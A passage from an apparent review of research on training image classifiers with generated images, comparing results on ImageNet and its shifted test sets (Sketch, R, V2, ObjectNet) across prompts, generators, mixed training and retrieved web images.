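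Detailed prompts restore some of that variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and used the descriptions as prompts. Coverage rose, density fell and accuracy improved, most clearly for the generators that had performed poorly with class names as prompts. The gains were mainly in shape and low-frequency content, and texture improved little. The method requires a real photograph for every generated image, so it is of limited use when real images are scarce.

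In their main experiments, Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested classification only on ordinary validation photographs, so it is unclear whether the decline extends to ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet. Drawings contain little of the texture that the newer generators render badly, so scores on ImageNet-Sketch might fall less than scores on photographs. But a generator that follows prompts more closely may produce fewer stray illustrations when the prompt is just "pirate ship", and the classifier would then lose any benefit from training on them. Imagen and Muse rank in opposite orders on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, which is a good reason not to predict scores on these other sets from ordinary accuracy.

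## Classifiers trained on real and generated images together

Training on generated images alone lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs so much that a developer who has real ones would normally keep them and add generated images. Bansal and Grover tested this on the full ImageNet with three training sets: ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, 1.3 million images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced from the 80 prompt templates, and all 2.6 million together. They trained five kinds of network (ResNet-18, ResNeXt-50, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNet-V2) from random weights on each set, with three runs of each.

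The table gives their top-1 accuracies in per cent for ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 that splits its layers into parallel groups.

| Training images | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.4 | 68.5 | 25.0 | 42.2 | 40.6 |
| Generated | 32.4 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 37.4 | 19.4 |
| Real and generated | 78.4 | 66.5 | 40.1 | 56.2 | 39.4 |

Adding generated images to real ones raises accuracy by 15 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 14 on ImageNet-R. On both sets, training on the two together works far better than training on either alone, so they must contribute different things. The network probably learns from the photographs how to separate similar classes, which generated images teach poorly, and from the generated images what those classes look like as drawings or toys.

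One network can learn to classify both real and generated images without losing accuracy on real ones. A ResNeXt-101 trained on real images scores 79.3% on the ImageNet validation set and 55.9% on 50,000 held-out generated images. When trained on both kinds of image, it scores 80.4% on the validation set and 89.0% on the generated images.

The ObjectNet result is less clear. Bansal and Grover report an average gain of about 1 point, but this ResNeXt-50 loses 1.2 points. If both figures come from the same runs, the other four networks must gain about 1.5 points on average. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 1 point. Each score also has a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points, because the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet contain only about 18,000 photographs. An effect of 1 point in either direction is therefore hard to distinguish from zero.

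The same network also loses 2 points on ImageNet-V2, although its validation accuracy stays the same. Both losses contradict the paper's claim that mixed training matches or beats real data on every shifted set. In slides for a 2023 workshop, Bansal and Grover claim only that mixed training helps in most cases, which fits these figures better.

To explain the uneven gains, Bansal and Grover measured the distance from each test set to the real and the generated training images. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of two sets of images in the feature space of an existing network. The generated images are closer than the real ones to ImageNet-Sketch (210 against 248) and ImageNet-R (190 against 225), but further from ImageNet-V2 (223 against 179) and ObjectNet (255 against 224). For ResNeXt-50, accuracy rises on the first two sets and falls slightly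 on the other two. The distances are rough, because they were computed class by class and ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class.

### Other ways of enlarging the training set

A text-to-image model is an expensive source of extra training data. Bansal and Grover compared it with three alternatives on ImageNet-100, each time adding 130,000 new images to 130,000 real ones. DeepAugment passes real photographs through image-processing networks while randomly disturbing the networks' internal values, which produces strange colours and textures. PixMix blends photographs with fractals and similar patterns. The third is a diffusion model trained on ImageNet alone, which takes a class label instead of a written prompt.

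The scores are averages over ResNet-18, ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101, and each shifted test set includes only the classes it shares with ImageNet-100.

| Training images | ImageNet-100 | V2 | Sketch | R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 85.7 | 74.8 | 28.4 | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| Real and DeepAugment | 86.7 | 76.5 | 45.2 | 67.2 | 44.9 |
| Real and PixMix | 85.3 | 73.7 | 32.7 | 56.6 | 43.9 |
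| Real and ImageNet-only diffusion model | 86.7 | 75.6 | 27.9 | 55.0 | 46.1 |
| Real and Stable Diffusion | 86.8 | 76.0 | 48.4 | 71.2 | 47.5 |

Stable Diffusion gives the best scores on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. DeepAugment achieves more than four fifths of Stable Diffusion's gain on both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, although it only distorts photographs the developer already has and produces no drawings. So most of the improvement on these two sets, at least with 100 classes, does not require a generator trained on billions of web images.

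PixMix may do better in normal use than it does here, because it usually makes a fresh mixture each time the classifier sees a picture. Bansal and Grover instead describe using it to generate a new dataset.

On ObjectNet, adding Stable Diffusion images raises accuracy from 42.3% to 47.5%, a much larger gain than on the full ImageNet. But images from the diffusion model trained only on ImageNet achieve nearly three quarters of that gain, raising accuracy to 46.1%. The classifier is trained on the same photographs as this model, so the model cannot add knowledge of unusual viewpoints from the wider web. The remaining difference of 1.4 points is too small to interpret, because the 13 shared classes contain only about 2,100 photographs and each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

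### Extra images or extra training

Doubling the training set can also double the amount of training. Bansal and Grover trained on the 1.3 million images of the full ImageNet for 40 epochs (passes through the training set), with 512 images per update, which makes about 100,000 updates. They describe no adjustment for the combined set in their appendix, so the mixed classifiers probably received about 200,000. A fair baseline would be a classifier trained on the real photographs for 80 epochs, but the paper doesn't include one.

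Longer training is unlikely to explain the gain on drawings. In the 100-class comparison, adding images from the ImageNet-only diffusion model also doubled the training set, but accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by half a point. Longer training could account for much of the improvement on ObjectNet, where every enlarged training set gave higher accuracy than the real images alone.

Bansal and Grover also ran an experiment that avoids the problem. They kept the total at 1.3 million images, replaced a growing share of the photographs with generated images, and averaged a ResNeXt-50's accuracy over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Accuracy rose at first, so some generated images helped more on these sets than the photographs they replaced. It then fell by 15% when the generated share rose from 75% to 100%.

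A ResNeXt-50 averages 26% over the four test sets when trained only on generated images and 44% when trained only on photographs. If the 15% is in percentage points, the classifier trained on three quarters generated images averages about 41%, which is worse than using photographs alone. The best share of generated images must then be below three quarters. The average also does not show how results differ between the sets, so a developer who cares about ObjectNet could not safely use it to choose a share.

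### More generated images and larger networks

It is easy to generate far more images than there are real ones, but early results suggested that training on so many lowers accuracy. Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, fine-tuned Imagen on ImageNet and added its output to the real photographs. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune*, report a validation accuracy of 78.2% for the ResNet-50 trained this way, against 76.7% for their own baseline trained only on real images. They also report that the benefit in Azizi and colleagues' experiments disappeared as generated images outnumbered real ones. Beyond 4.8 million generated images, four times the size of ImageNet, accuracy was lower than with photographs alone, and at nine times the size it was 2.7 points lower.

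Yu and colleagues blamed the fine-tuning, which they thought made the images too similar to ImageNet's and to each other. They used a text-to-image model without fine-tuning it and worked on the prompts instead. For each class, GPT-3.5 wrote 600 descriptions that specify the foreground, background, lighting and camera angle. They generated half of the images from these descriptions as photographs. For the other half, they replaced the word "photograph" in the prompt with one of 60 styles, including "sketch", "origami" and "embroidery". They also used GPT-3.5 and CLIP to choose the right meaning of ambiguous class names such as "crane".

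They also changed the training so that each batch contained roughly equal numbers of real and generated images, however many generated images were available. In the ResNets, real and generated images also had separate batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over the current batch.

The table shows the classifiers' top-1 accuracies before and after adding generated images. DeiT is a family of vision transformers. The ResNets and DeiT-S were trained on 7.2 million generated images, and the two larger transformers on 2.4 million.

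| Network | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 79.3 | 72.2 → 75.1 | 25.0 → 32.6 | 24.6 → 30.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.0 → 80.8 | 74.8 → 76.9 | 27.9 → 33.3 | 27.1 → 31.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.3 → 81.1 | 75.1 → 77.3 | 30.0 → 33.6 | 28.3 → 32.5 |
| DeiT-S | 79.0 → 81.3 | 74.7 → 77.6 | 28.5 → 42.3 | 27.9 → 39.7 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 → 83.0 | 77.4 → 79.2 | 36.3 → 47.7 | 34.5 → 44.1 |
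| DeiT-L | 82.2 → 83.5 | 78.8 → 79.5 | 39.9 → 50.0 | 37.2 → 46.5 |

Every network improved on every test set, including ordinary photographs. For ResNet-50, accuracy kept rising until there were six times as many generated images as real ones, and adding more made little difference.

These results don't prove that fine-tuning caused the earlier decline, because Yu and colleagues changed the prompts, the batches and the normalisation at the same time. They could not repeat Azizi and colleagues' experiment because neither the fine-tuned Imagen nor its images were public. Their own tests suggest that the decline could have come from too many generated images in each batch. Accuracy began to fall when they raised the share from 50% to 70%. If a training set has four or nine generated images for every real one and is sampled without balancing, the average share would be 80% or 90%.

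The transformers gain 10 to 14 points on ImageNet-Sketch, but the ResNets gain only 4 to 8. Bansal and Grover's ResNeXt-50 gained 15, with less than a fifth as many generated images and a similar share of non-photographic prompts. Separate normalisation may explain the ResNets' smaller gains. If they process every test image with the averages from real photographs, some of what they learned from generated drawings may not carry over to real drawings. The transformers have no batch normalisation to separate, and both the paper's DeiT runs and Bansal and Grover's ResNeXt-50 process real and generated images the same way. Yu and colleagues tested separate normalisation only on ordinary photographs, where it added 0.6 points for ResNet-50, so this explanation is a guess.

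Images generated from photographic prompts improved accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch half as much as images generated from style prompts. In a smaller experiment with 2.4 million generated images, a ResNet-50 scored 27.7% when all of the added images came from photographic prompts and 30.4% when all came from style prompts, against a baseline of 25.0%.

Yu and colleagues' ImageNet-R scores are not comparable with Bansal and Grover's. Yu and colleagues' ResNet-50 gets 76.7% on ImageNet and 24.6% on ImageNet-R, whereas the standard PyTorch version, with 76.1% on ImageNet, gets 36.2% on ImageNet-R in Sariyildiz and colleagues' results. Yu and colleagues probably allowed predictions from all 1,000 ImageNet labels instead of just the 200 in ImageNet-R.

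### The effect of having fewer photographs

On ObjectNet, mixed training gains about 5 points with 100 classes and about 1 point with 1,000. The gain could be larger with 100 classes because ImageNet-100 has fewer real photographs in total. It has as many per class as the full ImageNet, about 1,300, but a network learns general features such as edges, textures and shapes from all classes together.

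Training length also differs. Bansal and Grover trained for 88 epochs on ImageNet-100, which gives the real-data classifier only about 22,000 updates, compared with about 100,000 on the full set. That classifier may simply have had more to gain from additional training. For this reason, and because there are few ObjectNet classes, the two gains are a poor measure of how scarcity affects the value of generated images.

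Yu and colleagues ran a better test, keeping all 1,000 classes but using fewer photographs in each. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on the ordinary validation set, with 2.4 million generated images added in every case.

| Photographs per class | Real only | Real and generated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.8 | 61.0 | 13.1 |
| 200 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 6.4 |
| 500 | 68.0 | 73.1 | 5.1 |
| About 1,300 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 2.2 |

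The gain shrinks steadily as the number of photographs grows. An appendix gives 78.5% instead of 78.9% for what looks like the same setting as the last row, but the difference is too small to affect the trend. Only 100 photographs per class show few poses and backgrounds, so even flawed generated images fill some of the gaps. With 1,300 per class, the photographs already cover most of the variety that generated images could add.

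Photographs still improve a classifier much more per image than generated images do. For a classifier trained on 500 photographs per class, adding 2.4 million generated images raises accuracy by 5 points, while adding the roughly 800,000 photographs that complete ImageNet raises it by almost 9.

Longer training may account for some of the gains in the upper rows. Every classifier that used a reduced set of photographs trained for 100 epochs. If an epoch covers the whole combined set, the mixed classifier with 100 photographs per class processed about 25 times as many images as its counterpart. The counterpart could not have benefited fully from that much training, because a network trained on the same 100,000 photographs hundreds of times starts to memorise them. Still, some of the 13 points may come from the longer run.

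Yu and colleagues report only ordinary accuracy for these reduced sets, so their work does not show whether using fewer photographs also increases the gain on drawings or on ObjectNet. Bansal and Grover varied the numbers of photographs and generated images on ImageNet-100, using 25%, 50% or 100% of the available photographs and adding generated images equal to 50%, 100% or 200% of the full set. Average accuracy on the shifted sets rose whenever they added more of either kind.

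### Fine-tuning an existing classifier

A developer can also briefly fine-tune an existing classifier on a mixture of real and generated images. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tried this as a side experiment in *CNS-Bench*, which introduces a test set of generated images in which a change, such as falling snow, gradually becomes stronger.

Dünkel and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to make images of 100 ImageNet classes with 14 kinds of change. Six are weather conditions, and eight are styles modelled on ImageNet-R, such as cartoon, plush toy, graffiti and tattoo. The researchers first taught the generator a new "word" for each class from ImageNet photographs, so that the unaltered pictures would look like ImageNet's. Then they trained a small set of additional weights for each combination of class and change. Multiplying these weights by a larger number strengthens the change.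 They used the weights only in the last 75% of the denoising steps, which kept the object's overall shape and altered mainly its appearance.

To check that the images were realistic, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on half generated and half real ones.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 80.15 | 78.11 |
| ImageNet-R | 27.34 | 37.57 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-R rises by 10.2 points. The generated images use styles from ImageNet-R's own list of media, so training on them is close to training on real images of the kind in the test set.

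The classifier loses 2.0 points on ordinary images, although Dünkel and colleagues write that there is no significant decline. With 50,000 validation images, the standard error of each score is about 0.2 points, so the random choice of test images cannot explain the loss. The loss is also large in practical terms, close to the whole gain in accuracy on ordinary images that Yu and colleagues got from millions of generated images.

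The cause of the loss is uncertain because there is no control in which the same network trains further on real photographs alone. The original network's 80.15% comes from a carefully tuned training recipe, and further training with different settings could lower its accuracy regardless of which images are used. The change in settings could also have affected the ImageNet-R score, though probably not by 10 points.

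### Recent results with generators trained on ImageNet

*Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined 1 million real images with 1 or 3 million from EDM2, a newer generator trained on ImageNet itself that takes class labels instead of prompts. With 3 million generated images chosen at random, validation accuracy rose from 64.2% to 73.5% for a ViT-B and from 69.3% to 72.1% for a ResNet-50.

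Such large gains partly reflect weak baselines. The standard PyTorch ResNet-50, trained only on photographs, scores 4 points higher than Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 trained with the 3 million generated images as well. *ScoreMix* (2025), which also used EDM2, had an even weaker baseline. Adding its generated images, which blend two classes, raised a ResNet-50's score from 43.5% to 44.5%, which is little evidence of how they would affect a properly trained classifier.

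Liu and colleagues mainly studied which generated images to keep. Their method favours images that resemble real photographs of the class but differ from its most typical examples. With 3 million images selected this way, the ViT-B scored 74.0% and the ResNet-50 73.3%, slightly better than with a random choice. Keeping the images that CLIP rated as the best match for the class name gave 70.9% and 71.0%, worse than a random choice. This fits Adamkiewicz and colleagues' results on typical but unvaried images.

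Among the methods compared, the selected images also gave the best results on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet. Of these mixed-training studies, only Bansal and Grover's has scores for ObjectNet, and it has none for ImageNet-A.

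## Why sketches and renditions improve: evidence from prompts, generators and real-image controls

Generated images raise accuracy on drawings and renditions far more than on the other test sets, and three explanations are plausible. The prompts may describe the kind of picture the tests contain, since "a sketch of a {class}" is one of the 80 templates. The generator may have learned renditions from the web and reproduce them even when the prompt mentions no style. Training on generated images may also have a more general effect, such as making a classifier rely on an object's outline instead of its surface.

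All three explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If the gains come mostly from style words in the prompts, photographic prompts should give much smaller gains. If the web's renditions are essential, a generator that doesn't produce them should give little or no gain, and real drawings from the web should work at least as well as generated ones. If the benefit is general, photorealistic images should also help, and so should other changes to the training set that add no drawings.

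### Prompts with and without style words

Bansal and Grover compared prompts on ImageNet-100. Each time, they added 130,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 130,000 photographs, changing only how the model generated its images. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Images added to the photographs | ImageNet-100 | V2 | Sketch | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 74.8 | 28.6 | 49.8 |
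| "a photo of a {class}" | 87.4 | 75.6 | 35.7 | 59.5 |
| "a rendition of a {class}" | 87.4 | 76.0 | 46.3 | 67.8 |
| 80 templates | 86.8 | 76.0 | 48.4 | 71.2 |

Replacing "photo" with "rendition" in the prompt adds 10.6 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 8.3 on ImageNet-R, but nothing on the validation photographs. Both versions use a single template and the same number of images, so the style word is the only planned difference. Bansal and Grover give no error bars for these scores, but the two test sets contain roughly 5,000 drawings and 3,000 renditions of the 100 classes, so chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. The full list of templates, which includes origami, plush toys and tattoos, adds only another 2 or 3 points. The single "rendition" prompt therefore achieves 84% to 89% of the total gain, and the change of word alone accounts for 54% on ImageNet-Sketch and 39% on ImageNet-R.

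The photographic prompt also helps, and its share of the gain is easy to work out:

share = (accuracy with "a photo of a" − accuracy without generated images) / (accuracy with 80 templates − accuracy without generated images)

This gives 36% (7.1 / 19.8) on ImageNet-Sketch and 45% (9.7 / 21.4) on ImageNet-R. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with 1,000 classes, where photographic prompts gave half the gain of style prompts on ImageNet-Sketch.

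Part of that share does not depend on text-to-image models. Images from a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, which Bansal and Grover used as a comparison, raised ImageNet-R accuracy by 5.2 points but did not help on ImageNet-Sketch. If the effects simply add up, about a quarter of the gain on ImageNet-R comes from having more images of almost any kind (or from the longer training that goes with them), another fifth from Stable Diffusion's "photo" images, and the remaining 55% from the style words. On ImageNet-Sketch, the style words account for 64% of the gain.

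It is unclear why the "photo" images help with drawings. Stable Diffusion may produce some illustrations despite the prompt, as it did when Sariyildiz and colleagues asked for a "pirate ship". Bansal and Grover did not count how many of these images were photographic, and they recommend a large human evaluation. Without that count, the 36% and 45% are upper limits on what photorealistic generated images contribute.

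A classifier can improve on drawings without training on any. DeepAugment, which only distorts photographs, raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch to 45.2%, compared with 35.7% from the "photo" images. Its strange colours and textures make an object's surface a less reliable clue to its class, so the classifier probably learns to rely more on shape. Generated drawings may help partly for the same reason. The large effect of the word "rendition" therefore shows that the style of the training images matters, but it doesn't show that the classifier has learned what drawings look like.

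The faulty textures of generated images, which Adamkiewicz and colleagues traced partly to image compression, might have a similar effect. But the diffusion model trained only on ImageNet also works on compressed images, so its pictures probably had similar flaws, yet they did not improve accuracy on drawings. If faulty textures help at all, they need to be more extreme than those such a model produces.

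Bansal and Grover also generated images without text, by giving Stable Diffusion CLIP's numerical summary of a real photograph. These images were the most varied by their CLIP-based measure, ahead of even the real photographs, but accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose by only 3.6 points. Variety alone therefore does not produce the large gain, although the comparison is not entirely fair, because the human judges found the intended object in only 54% of these images, compared with 86% of images generated from class names.

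The ImageNet-R score for this method is probably misprinted. The paper's table gives 50.0%, but the five scores in that row average 57.6%, while the printed average is 59.5%. An ImageNet-R score of 59.5% would produce the printed average, although an error in another column could also explain the mismatch.

The remaining method started from a photograph, added noise and denoised it with the class name in the prompt. Accuracy was 46.7% on ImageNet-Sketch and 71.4% on ImageNet-R, almost the same as with the 80 templates alone. This is to be expected, because the added noise erases nearly all of the photograph and the prompt therefore determines most of the generated image.

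### The same comparison without real photographs

The prompts have an even larger effect when the classifier is trained without real photographs. Fan and colleagues report scores for three kinds of prompt at many dataset sizes, all with Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 2. To compare classifiers of similar accuracy, the table shows the four training sets that give about 45% on ImageNet-V2.

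| Training images | Millions | V2 | Sketch | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.25 | 45.1 | 10.2 | 19.6 |
| Generated, captions | 1 | 45.3 | 19.5 | 35.7 |
| Generated, class names | 8 | 44.9 | 31.0 | 50.4 |
| Generated, 80 templates | 2 | 45.1 | 39.7 | 61.9 |

At this level of ordinary accuracy, training on the template images gives more than three times the ImageNet-R score of training on real photographs, and almost four times the ImageNet-Sketch score. Images generated from captions of ImageNet's own photographs give the smallest advantage, as expected if image style matters, but they still nearly double both scores. This is the best evidence here that generated images can help without style words in the prompts. It doesn't prove a general benefit, because the generator could still produce a painting from a caption such as "Tench, a man holding a fish".

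The training sets also differ in size. The classifier trained on photographs saw only 250,000 of them, and a larger training set may improve accuracy on drawings more than on ordinary photographs. Comparing sets of the same size removes this problem, but the classifiers then no longer have equal accuracy on ordinary photographs. With 1 million training images each, classifiers trained on images generated from captions score lower than those trained on real photographs on both ImageNet-Sketch (19.5% against 29.4%) and ImageNet-R (35.7% against 40.3%), while those trained on images generated from templates score higher (33.5% and 52.9%).

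Training on more images does not make up for prompts without style words. A classifier trained on 64 million images generated from captions scores only 32.2% on ImageNet-Sketch and 53.2% on ImageNet-R, about the same as one trained on 1 million images generated from the templates.

The templates give lower accuracy than captions on ordinary photographs. Classifiers trained on 1.3 million generated images reach 49.9% on the ImageNet validation set with templates and 55.0% with captions. Fan and colleagues found that the validation loss also falls more slowly as the set of template images grows. Some of the generated images are drawings, from which a classifier learns little about telling similar animals apart in photographs. A developer with plenty of real photographs can ignore this drawback, because the classifier already learns those distinctions from them.

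### Generators with different habits

Prompts alone don't explain the improvement, because different generators give different results with the same prompts. With 1 million caption-prompted images, classifiers trained on Muse and Stable Diffusion images have similar ordinary accuracy (44.1% and 45.3% on ImageNet-V2), but the Muse-trained classifier is about 8 points better on both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

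The reason could be that Muse's training data contains more illustrations, or that building pictures from a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens simplifies textures. Outsiders can't check the data, because Fan and colleagues used a version of Muse trained on Google's internal sources.

Bansal and Grover changed the generator by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, then trained a ResNeXt-50 on 1.3 million of its images, with and without the real photographs.

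| Training images | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 32.4 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 37.4 | 19.4 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 38.1 | 28.0 | 9.4 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| Real | 78.4 | 68.5 | 25.0 | 42.2 | 40.6 |
| Real and base generator | 78.4 | 66.5 | 40.1 | 56.2 | 39.4 |
| Real and fine-tuned generator | 78.0 | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.5 | 37.5 |

In synthetic-only training, fine-tuning raises accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.7 points but halves the ImageNet-R score and more than halves the ImageNet-Sketch score. In mixed training, the gain on ImageNet-Sketch shrinks from 15.1 points to 3.2, and the gain on ImageNet-R disappears. (The paper's text gives 56.2% for ImageNet-Sketch in the last row, but the 28.2% in its table agrees with the average printed there.)

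Both the base and fine-tuned generators were first trained on the same web images, but fine-tuning changed the kind of picture the generator produced for a class name. A generator trained on renditions therefore helps classifiers recognize drawings only if its output still includes drawings or something with a similar effect.

The paper does not make clear whether Bansal and Grover used the 80 templates with the fine-tuned generator or just the class names. If they used just the class names, the experiment changed the prompts as well as the generator. In Fan and colleagues' results with 1 million images, replacing the templates with class names lowers accuracy by a relative 31% on ImageNet-Sketch and 22% on ImageNet-R. Bansal and Grover's fine-tuning lowered it by 56% and 51%, so a change of prompt probably can't explain the whole loss.

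Fine-tuning also lowers the synthetic-only score on ObjectNet by 2.7 points. ObjectNet contains no renditions, so the generated photographs must also have become less useful for some purposes. They may have become more like typical ImageNet photographs in viewpoint and background as well as in style. But the relative loss on ObjectNet is only 14%, so the loss of renditions is probably the larger effect.

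CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images, shows a similar trade-off. Without any ImageNet training, the version that Bansal and Grover tested correctly classifies 68.3% of the real validation images and 71.9% of a separate set of images generated from the 80 templates. Fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs raises its accuracy to 81.3% on the real images but lowers it to 64.1% on the generated ones. The comparison favours CLIP somewhat, because Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder to interpret its prompts.

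### What the distances between image sets can show

The Fréchet inception distances reported earlier fit this picture, since the template images are closer than ImageNet's photographs to ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. The formula for the measure is:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets of images, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when the two sets have the same average and covariance.

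The usual version of the measure describes each image with 2,048 features, so estimating a covariance matrix reliably takes thousands of images. Each class-by-class distance to ImageNet-V2 uses only ten test images, which can vary in at most nine independent directions. Small samples inflate the measure, which probably explains why the distance between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 is 179 even though the two sets are very similar.

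The test sets also have different numbers of images per class, so a reader can't conclude from the scores that one test set is further from ImageNet than another. Comparing real and generated training images on the same test set is safer, because the bias is then about the same for both.

The size of a difference in distance also poorly predicts the change in accuracy. The generated images are 38 points closer than the real ones to ImageNet-Sketch and 44 points further from ImageNet-V2. For the ResNeXt-50, mixed training raises accuracy by 15 points on ImageNet-Sketch and lowers it by only 2 on ImageNet-V2, probably because the classifier still trains on all of the real photographs, so adding less relevant images does little harm.

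Fan and colleagues used larger samples, comparing 50,000 generated images at a time with the ImageNet validation set, and found only a moderate relation between distance and accuracy. With captions, for example, Imagen's images at a guidance scale of 1.5 had a distance of 4.5, and training on them gave 61.5% accuracy. Stable Diffusion's images at a scale of 2 had a smaller distance of 2.5, but training on them gave only 55.0%.

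The distances also do not show why a set of images moves closer to ImageNet-Sketch. The set may contain drawings, or its photographs may have plainer backgrounds or weaker textures. Distances for the "photo" images and the fine-tuned generator's images would have helped separate these possibilities, but Bansal and Grover do not report them.

### Real images from the generator's training data

Stable Diffusion learned to draw from LAION, so a developer could skip the generator and search LAION for suitable pictures. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, argue that every study of generated training data should include this comparison. Their reasoning uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory:

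I(S; T) ≤ I(D; T)

If the generated images S depend on a task T only through the generator's training data D, they cannot contain more information about the task than the data did. In terms of mutual information, I(S; T) ≤ I(D; T).

The inequality applies only loosely to Stable Diffusion, whose text encoder comes from OpenAI's CLIP and was therefore trained on a different collection of images and captions. The prompts can also add information. Nor does the inequality account for convenience, since a generator can produce thousands of pictures of a class that has only a few in LAION. But it does mean that comparing targeted generated images with untargeted real ones is unfair, because the benefit may come from the targeting.

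Geng and colleagues took a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, the part of LAION with about 2 billion captioned images, and fine-tuned it on either Stable Diffusion 1.5 images or real images retrieved from LAION-2B. They did this for five tasks: ImageNet, textures, aircraft, cars and flowers. At equal dataset sizes, the retrieved images gave equal or better results on every task.

The difference was largest for aircraft. With the final layer refitted, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Matching the accuracy from 15,000 retrieved images took 500,000 generated ones. On ImageNet, when the final layer was not refitted, fine-tuning on generated images lowered the model's accuracy, while fine-tuning on retrieved images raised it.

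Geng and colleagues also added noise to the retrieved images and denoised them with Stable Diffusion, which introduces the generator's faults but keeps much of the original content. On ImageNet, accuracy did not fall significantly until the noise was fairly strong. Accuracy on aircraft fell with any amount of noise, but images altered with fairly strong noise were still much better training data than fully generated ones. Much of the disadvantage of generated images therefore comes from their content, such as aircraft with the wrong number of engines.

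None of the five tasks uses a shifted test set, and Geng and colleagues leave robustness to future work. Their results show that, for ordinary recognition, the generator adds nothing that a search of its training data could not provide, but they don't show this for drawings, where details such as the exact shape of an engine matter less and a generator may do comparatively well.

Testing Geng and colleagues' fine-tuned models on ImageNet-Sketch would not settle the question. For ImageNet, they searched LAION with CLIP's prompt templates, so the retrieved images probably include real sketches and toys. The captions used to generate the synthetic images were written by a language model and mostly add a background or a neighbouring object rather than a style. Models fine-tuned on retrieved images might therefore do better simply because more of those images are renditions. Both kinds of fine-tuning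 also started from a CLIP model already trained on LAION-2B, including its drawings.

Classifiers trained from random weights avoid that last problem. Geng and colleagues cite an earlier study by Burg and colleagues, which trained ResNets from scratch on real images plus either retrieved or generated ones. Retrieved images worked better when real data were scarce, and the two worked equally well with the full ImageNet. This set-up is closer to that of the mixed-training experiments, but the results cited are again for ordinary recognition.

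Another approach is to remove renditions from the web data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They sorted part of LAION into natural images and renditions, trained CLIP models on each, and found that a significant part of CLIP's accuracy on rendition test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, depends on having seen renditions in training. They trained no text-to-image models, so the result applies to generated images only by analogy. Still, the result makes it less likely that Stable Diffusion, which was trained on the same collection, invents styles missing from the web data.

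Stable Diffusion may have trained on some of the test images. Geng and colleagues found 145,370 copies or close matches of ImageNet's training photographs in their retrieved ImageNet data, 5.6% of the set. The pictures in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R also come from the web, so LAION could well contain some of them. A few copies among billions of images would not explain a 15-point gain, but they are another reason not to assume these test sets are unlike the generator's training data.

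None of these studies compares generated renditions with real ones from LAION in the setting where the gains appeared. To do this, researchers could use the 80 templates both as prompts for Stable Diffusion and as search queries for LAION, remove any test images from the retrieved set, add equal numbers of generated or retrieved images to ImageNet's photographs, and train classifiers from random weights. If the retrieved images raised ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R scores as much as the generated ones, the generator would only be a convenient way to obtain renditions that already exist. If the generated images did better, researchers could then train a text-to-image model on web data without renditions and test whether its images still help.

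## Corruption robustness of released synthetic-trained models

Noise, blur and heavy compression damage the fine detail of ordinary photographs, so gains on drawings may not carry over to corruption tests. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues compared four released models trained on generated images with nine trained on real ones in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024).

Two of the four models are Sariyildiz and colleagues' 1,000-class ResNet-50 and Fan and colleagues' ViT-B. The ViT-B was trained on 16 million images that Stable Diffusion generated from plain class names. The text of Fan and colleagues' paper gives the training set as about 1 million images, but its tables list 16 million, and the model's accuracy is consistent with the larger figure. The third is a CLIP model trained on 371 million generated images with captions and tested without training on ImageNet labels.

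The fourth, SynCLR, is an encoder trained without class labels on 600 million generated images. A language model expands a concept into a prompt, the generator makes several pictures from it, and the encoder learns to give those pictures similar features. Singh and colleagues then fitted a linear final layer on real ImageNet photographs, so SynCLR's scores also depend on real images. They did the same for DINOv2, MoCo v3 and MAE, three encoders trained on real images.

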